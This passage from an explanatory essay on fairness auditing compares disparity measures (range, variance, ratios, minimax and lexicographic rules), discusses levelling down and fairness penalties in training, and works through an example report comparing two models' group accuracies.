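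ISO (2024) published the final version, ISO/IEC 19795-10, in October 2024. It keeps the same two measures and includes aggregate measures only in a non-binding annex. The standard does not list the range or the standard deviation as a method for more than two groups, although it allows a simple difference as well as a ratio for two groups. It also covers sample sizes and how to report uncertainty. ISO has since marked it for revision.

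### The case for ratios in speaker verification

Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024) argue in *As Biased as You Measure* that auditors of speaker verification should use ratios. They were trying to explain why published audits contradict each other. One study found that systems worked worse for women and for people from outside the US. Another, which trained and tested on the same dataset, found that systems worked better for women, and better for UK than US speakers.

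Hutiri and colleagues tested one system on 16 groups, formed from two genders and eight nationalities. They compared FDR with a measure called Normalised Reliability Bias (NRB):

$$\text{NRB} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\ln\frac{y_k}{y_{\text{average}}}\right|$$

Here $y_k$ is a group's error rate. NRB is zero when every group has the average rate and has no upper limit.

At a strict setting with an average false positive rate of 0.1%, FDR calculated from false positives alone was about 0.99, which Hutiri and colleagues interpreted as almost no bias. NRB was about 0.65, so a typical group's rate was roughly twice or half the average. The false positive rate for Indian men was 0.5%, five times the average.

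To show that this gap matters, the paper gives the example of an attacker who tries to unlock a stolen device once a minute. At the average rate, the attacker would probably get in after about 17 hours, but if the device belonged to an Indian man, it would take about three and a half hours.

This is a good argument against reading 0.99 as proof of fairness. It is a weaker argument that FDR and NRB contradict each other, because they use different scales and neither has an agreed cut-off for bias. However, as the system becomes stricter and false positives become rarer, FDR shows the disparity in false positives shrinking, while NRB shows it growing.

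FDR takes the difference between the extreme groups, while NRB averages ratios over all groups. Hutiri and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice between differences and ratios, and the arithmetic supports this. Including the middle groups cannot explain why NRB is high, because an average of absolute differences would be even smaller than the half-point range.

### Two changes at once on Twitter

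The Twitter study by Ghosh and colleagues has the same complication. Their average-case measure, the mean absolute deviation, is in units of likes and retweets, while their worst-case measure is based on a ratio and has no units.

If a busy day doubled every author's engagement, the mean absolute deviation would double and the worst-case measure would stay the same. Changes in total activity, rather than the groups between the extremes, may therefore explain part of the difference in how closely the two measures followed individual inequality. Dividing the mean absolute deviation by each day's average would separate the two explanations.

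### When the base metric causes the disagreement

Some comparisons use the same summary measure and change only the base metric. Alsayed grouped people in a face-recognition dataset by their initials and used the range to summarize disparities in accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. As he raised the threshold for declaring a match, the range in accuracy fell from about 17 points to 7, while the range in false negative rates rose. This conflict is between base metrics, so it doesn't help in choosing between range and variance.

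Alsayed also created a Fairness Disagreement Index, which combines how differently two metrics score the groups with how differently they rank them. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for his main model, which he interprets as substantial disagreement. But in his table of results at one threshold, the four groups rank in the same order on all three metrics.

This may be because ranking each metric from lowest to highest puts the best values last for accuracy but first for error. With that ranking, the formula gives an index of about 0.91 for the figures in his table. Using the error rate instead of accuracy would reduce the index to 0.02.

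The table is also inconsistent. Accuracy on a set of pairs must lie between one minus the false positive rate and one minus the false negative rate. For the first group, these limits are 95% and 97%, but the listed accuracy is 90%. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often fairness metrics disagree in practice.

Hutiri and colleagues compared the equal error rate with a detection cost that weights the two kinds of error. The equal error rate for German women was 3.8 times that for Australian women, but the detection cost was only 1.7 times as high. Indian men did better than average on the equal error rate (0.88 times the average) but much worse on the detection cost (1.57 times). Changing the summary measure could not settle which result to use, because the two base metrics measure different things.

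For the speaker-verification systems that Chouchane and colleagues tested, the choice of error type affects the ranking more than the choice between range and standard deviation. When the systems are ranked by range, switching from false non-matches to false matches reverses the order of three of the ten pairs. Replacing the range with the standard deviation for the same error type reverses one. ResNetSE34V2 has a smaller range than ResNetSE34L for false non-matches (6.34 points against 8.02) but a larger one for false matches (5.66 against 4.67). Indian speakers have the highest false match rate under ResNetSE34V2, at 6.11%, but no false non-matches. They would therefore seem the worst-served group to a bank worried about fraud and the best-served to one worried about locking out customers.

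## What do both measures leave out, and what should be reported beside them?

The bank and its customers worry about different errors because errors affect them differently. Neither the range nor the variance accounts for these effects. Both also leave out the model's overall accuracy and which groups do better.

### Level, identity and cost

Like model C, any model with equal results for every group scores zero on both measures. If the base metric is the share of applicants approved for a loan, a lender can reach a range of zero by approving everyone or no one.

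The measures also stay the same if two groups swap results. Suppose groups 1 and 5 in model A swapped, so that group 1 had 82% accuracy and group 5 had 94%. The range would still be 12 points and the standard deviation 3.79. Even the size-weighted variance would stay at 12.5, because model A's values are symmetric around 88%. But group 1 contains 60% of the users, so overall accuracy would fall from 91.3% to 84.7%.

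Swapping two groups' error rates can matter even when the groups are the same size, if one of them has a history of exclusion. Howard and colleagues cite the wrongful arrests of three Black men in the United States, which followed face-recognition matches and became public in the summer of 2020. If a system's false match rates for Black and white men were swapped, its range would stay the same, but its errors would no longer add to a history of unequal policing.

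Measures of inequality among individuals have a similar limitation. In a toy example from Ghosh and colleagues, six people in two groups share a resource. When two people from different groups swap their shares, the Gini index across individuals stays at 0.25, while the mean absolute deviation between the groups falls from 13.33 to zero.

How much harm an error does depends on what the system is used for. Lin and colleagues describe medical dictation software that makes more errors with accented speech, including wrong drug names and dosages, and voice authentication that locks people out of their bank accounts as their voices change with age. A ten-point gap produces the same range in either system. An auditor can partly correct for this by choosing a base metric that gives more harmful errors more weight, but the same error can also harm some people more than others, as when a voice interface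 fails for someone who cannot type.

### The levelling-down objection

Cutting accuracy for the best-served group shrinks both the range and the variance, even if no other group gains. Philosophers call such a change levelling down, and they use it as an objection to the view that only equality matters, because on that view it is an improvement.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to fairness measures, using the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower true positive rate (recall) for Black patients. Suppose recall is 85% for white patients and 70% for Black patients. The developer first lowers the threshold for flagging Black patients, which raises their recall to 78% but also leads to more unnecessary scans. Lowering it further would cause too many false alarms, so a gap of seven points remains. The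 developer could close this gap by raising the threshold for white patients until their recall is also 78%. The range would then be zero, but the system would miss 70 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

Automatic methods tend to take both steps because reversing an uncertain prediction has little effect on expected accuracy. A method that has to equalise recall and keep accuracy high will therefore reverse uncertain predictions in both groups, in opposite directions. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and co-authors, who proved that this is the best strategy for a well-calibrated classifier.

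Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn on census income data and an example from AIF360 on German credit data. In both, the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group's results got worse. They acknowledge that this does not show whether the loss was necessary to help the other group. In another test on the income data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to the men's level without lowering the men's rate, so the loss was unnecessary at least in that case. Their method usually reduces overall accuracy more than the standard one does for the same narrowing of the gap.

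More recent work has found the same pattern. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that adjusts decision thresholds lowered both overall and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. The method equalises error rates, so it limits every group to rates that the model can achieve for the hardest group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated online advertising and found that a parity requirement left men worse off and women no better off. This levelling down stopped when the simulated platform also had to show the advertisement as many times as before.

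### When a smaller gap might justify a loss

One reply is that equality is valuable in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that most egalitarians are pluralists, who also value welfare. A pluralist need not approve of every case of levelling down, and can say that the equalised cancer system is better in one respect but worse overall.

Equality can also have indirect benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of US college sport, where the best-funded men's teams receive more than a college could afford to give every team, so a fair budget has to cut some of their privileges. Another example is Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage. It treated everyone equally badly for a time to press the state to extend marriage to all couples.

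These arguments fit some uses of AI better than others. When a model allocates a fixed number of jobs, one group's selection rate can rise only if another's falls. But in cancer screening, screening one patient accurately doesn't prevent the model from screening others accurately. A developer might still refuse to release a model that works well only for the majority, to force improvements for everyone else. That could be justified, but a table of accuracies can't show whether it will work.

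The other main reply is that disparity measures are meant for diagnosis, not for measuring welfare. They show an auditor that groups receive different results, and someone then has to investigate why. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this defence for diagnosis but object to using the measures to select models. In practice the two uses are hard to separate. A developer who sorts hundreds of models by standard deviation and deploys the top-ranked one is selecting by disparity, even without a special training method.

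### Maximising the worst-group value

An alternative is to choose the model whose worst-served group has the highest accuracy. Researchers call this minimax fairness because it minimises the maximum error across groups. The worst-group accuracies are 82% for model A, 83% for B and 80% for C, so B ranks first and C last. Lowering group 1's accuracy would not improve model A's score.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model with equal error rates across groups can never be better for any group than a minimax model from the same set of candidates. A minimax model keeps the highest group error rate as low as possible. If another candidate has the same error rate for every group, that rate is also its highest, so no group's error rate under the minimax model can exceed it.

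Their training method alternates between training a model on weighted data and increasing the weight of the groups with the highest errors. The final system picks at random among the models from all the rounds. On the COMPAS reoffending data, their method produced group errors from about 29.5% to 32.5%, while a method that equalised the errors gave every group an error of 38% to 39%. These results are for the training data, so they don't show how well either method would work on new defendants.

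Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, measured the effect of equalising a minimax model's performance across groups after training. They predicted deaths in intensive care for eight groups, formed from age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. They included the outcome because ordinarily trained models performed poorly for patients who died.

| Method | Accuracy, all patients | Average of group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy | Range |
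|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

Equalising reduced the range by 5.7 points and the average group accuracy by 6 points, without helping the worst-served group. The remaining range of 11.4 points is probably mostly chance. The average across the eight groups is only 0.3 points above the lowest value, so the range between them can be about 3 points at most. The figures are consistent if Martinez and colleagues calculated the range in each of their five random splits of the data and then averaged the results.

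With two groups, minimising the range and minimising the highest error give the same result, provided the developer considers only models that cannot be improved for one group without harming the other. Martinez and colleagues point out that the results can differ with more groups. Suppose three groups have error rates of 5%, 20% and 30% under one model, and 10%, 12% and 31% under another. The second model has the smaller range, 21 points against 25, but higher error rates for both the worst-served and best-served groups.

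### What the worst-group value misses

The worst-group value does not depend on any other group's result. Model B scores 83%, and so would a model with 83% accuracy for every group. A model with 99% accuracy for four groups and 82% for the fifth would score lower than B. Choosing B over that model would raise group 5's accuracy by one point and lower that of each other group by 6 to 16 points.

When models are chosen by their result for the worst-off group, a group that is hard to serve under any model can dominate the choice. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) discusses this problem for a method that compresses data into fewer dimensions. If one group's data cannot be compressed well, its result limits the score, however well the method could do for the others. The paper instead compares each group's result with the best possible for that group alone, and minimises the largest shortfall.

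The choice of base metric can also make minimax fairness trivial. A model that predicts that no defendant will reoffend has a false positive rate of zero for every group. Diana and colleagues therefore cap the highest group error and minimise overall error within that limit. For COMPAS, reducing every group's false positive rate to zero gave an overall error of 44%, while allowing rates up to 5% lowered it to 39%.

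In *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), Diana, Gill and colleagues extend the rule to the other groups. They take the models with the best possible worst-group result and choose the one with the best result for the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on. This would favour model B over the model with 83% accuracy for everyone. However, small measurement errors can greatly change the outcome. Suppose one model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The rule selects the first model because its highest error is lower. If the developer overestimates the lowest achievable maximum by 0.1 points, choosing between the two models at random also becomes acceptable. The expected errors are then 50.1%, 25% and 25%. This halves the second-highest error, so the rule selects the mixture, and the third group's error rises from zero to 25%.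 The paper proposes an approximate version of the rule that avoids this instability.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead suggest a minimum standard that every group's result must reach. With a minimum accuracy of 81%, A and B would pass and C would fail. The developer could then choose between A and B on other grounds, such as overall accuracy, and would gain nothing by making the model worse for group 1. Someone has to defend the minimum, which Mittelstadt and colleagues see as an advantage because it makes people discuss how much harm is acceptable.

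### Using the measures as training targets

Training can include a penalty for disparity. A penalty on the range acts only on the extreme groups, which are groups 1 and 5 in model A. A penalty on the variance pushes every group towards the mean, in proportion to this slope:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{variance}}{\partial y_k} = \frac{2(y_k-\bar{y})}{K}$$

In model B, this pushes equally on all four groups that are 5 points from the mean, moving two up and two down.

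Whether harming a group improves the training objective depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose training minimises the overall error rate plus λ times the variance, both in percentage-point units. In model A, lowering group 1's accuracy by one point adds 0.6 to the overall error, because the group contains 60% of users, and reduces the variance by 2.24. The total therefore falls if λ is above 0.27. If the best-served group contained only 5% of users, the threshold would be about 0.02. For a penalty on the range, the corresponding thresholds are 0.6 and 0.05. Raising group 5's accuracy by one point would reduce either penalty by the same amount and also lower the overall error, but the model may not be able to do that.

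Both kinds of target are in use. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a penalty that adds up the squared gaps between the groups' average scores, which equals the variance of those averages times the square of the number of groups. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) penalises only the worst subgroup in each small batch of training images. If a batch lacks the cases needed to calculate the penalty, the penalty is zero, so the makeup of the batches affects which groups the training helps.

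*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* shows that such penalties were inefficient on three samples of employment data. As the penalty for unfairness increased, training produced models that could be improved for one gender without getting worse for the other. The paper's method trains on a weighted average of the groups' losses and adjusts only the weights to reduce the chosen measure. The weights cannot be negative, so the method never rewards raising a group's loss. In tests with seven fairness measures, it reduced the chosen measure further than minimax training did, without lowering accuracy on new data.

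Training for the worst-served group can still narrow the range. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for diagnosing strokes, used this approach with 12 subgroups, and the range fell from 12.8 to 2.3 percentage points over 500 passes through the training data. But the target that works best on training data may not work best on new data. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) compressed activity-monitor data from several age groups. Minimising only the worst group's shortfall worked best for that group on the training data, but adding overall error to the target could give the worst-served group a better result on held-out test data.

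A legal target can also have side effects. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta must limit the "variance" of housing advertisements on its platforms. This is not the statistical variance. It is calculated by taking the absolute difference between each group's share of the eligible audience's ad views and its share of the particular advertisement's views, adding these differences, and halving the total. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but 40% and 60% of the advertisement's views, the result is 10%. For gender, 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views must have a result below 10%.

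In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced the measured disparity, but the advertisements reached fewer people and cost more per person. Meta's target counts views rather than people, so a platform could also meet it by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same users. When Imana and colleagues instead split the budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so the loss of reach came from how Meta chose to meet the target.

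### A worked report on models A and B

Suppose the company uses its model to answer phone calls about benefit claims, and has promised that no group will get much worse service than another. Before testing, it writes down how it will choose:

1. It will reject any model if another is at least as accurate for every group and more accurate for at least one.
2. It will compare the remaining models by range, because a limit on the range applies to every pair of groups, as the promise does.
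3. It will treat ranges less than three points apart as a tie and choose the cheaper model.

The first rule eliminates model C, which would otherwise be chosen for its range of zero. The company then tests A and B on the same 10,000 people, with each group represented in proportion to its share of users. Suppose the results match the accuracies used throughout. The intervals come from a standard formula for sampling error.

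| Group | People tested | Accuracy, A | 95% interval, A | Accuracy, B | 95% interval, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 94% | 93.4–94.6% | 93% | 92.4–93.6% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 88% | 86.6–89.4% | 93% | 91.9–94.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 88% | 86.0–90.0% | 88% | 86.0–90.0% |
| 4 | 500 | 88% | 85.2–90.8% | 83% | 79.7–86.3% |
| 5 | 500 | 82% | 78.6–85.4% | 83% | 79.7–86.3% |

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
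|---|---|---|
| Range | 12 points | 10 points |
| Standard deviation, groups counted equally | 3.79 points | 4.47 points |
| Standard deviation, corrected for sampling error | 3.65 points | 4.34 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 82% (group 5) | 83% (groups 4 and 5) |
| Overall accuracy | 91.3% | 91.5% |

The ranges are two points apart, so the company treats the models as tied and chooses the cheaper one. The group values support treating them as tied. Half of B's advantage comes from group 1, where B is one point less accurate than A. The other half comes from group 5, where B is right for 415 people and A for 410. Even if the models disagreed about only those five people, all five would favor the same model by chance one time in 16. If the company tested each model on different people, it would need about 22,600 people from group 5 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point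 difference.

The report includes the standard deviation even though the company did not use it to decide. A reader who prefers that measure can see that it favours A and that much of the difference comes from group 4, where B is wrong for 25 more people than A. Writing down the rule beforehand prevents the company from choosing whichever measure favours the model it already wanted.

The company should also name the worst-served group and check whether it stays the same when the model is retrained. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, the worst-served combination of race and sex differed between two versions of a model in 58.4% of comparisons, even though only the random seed had changed. If group 4 came last after some training runs and group 5 after others, improving the model for only one of them might not raise the worst-group value.
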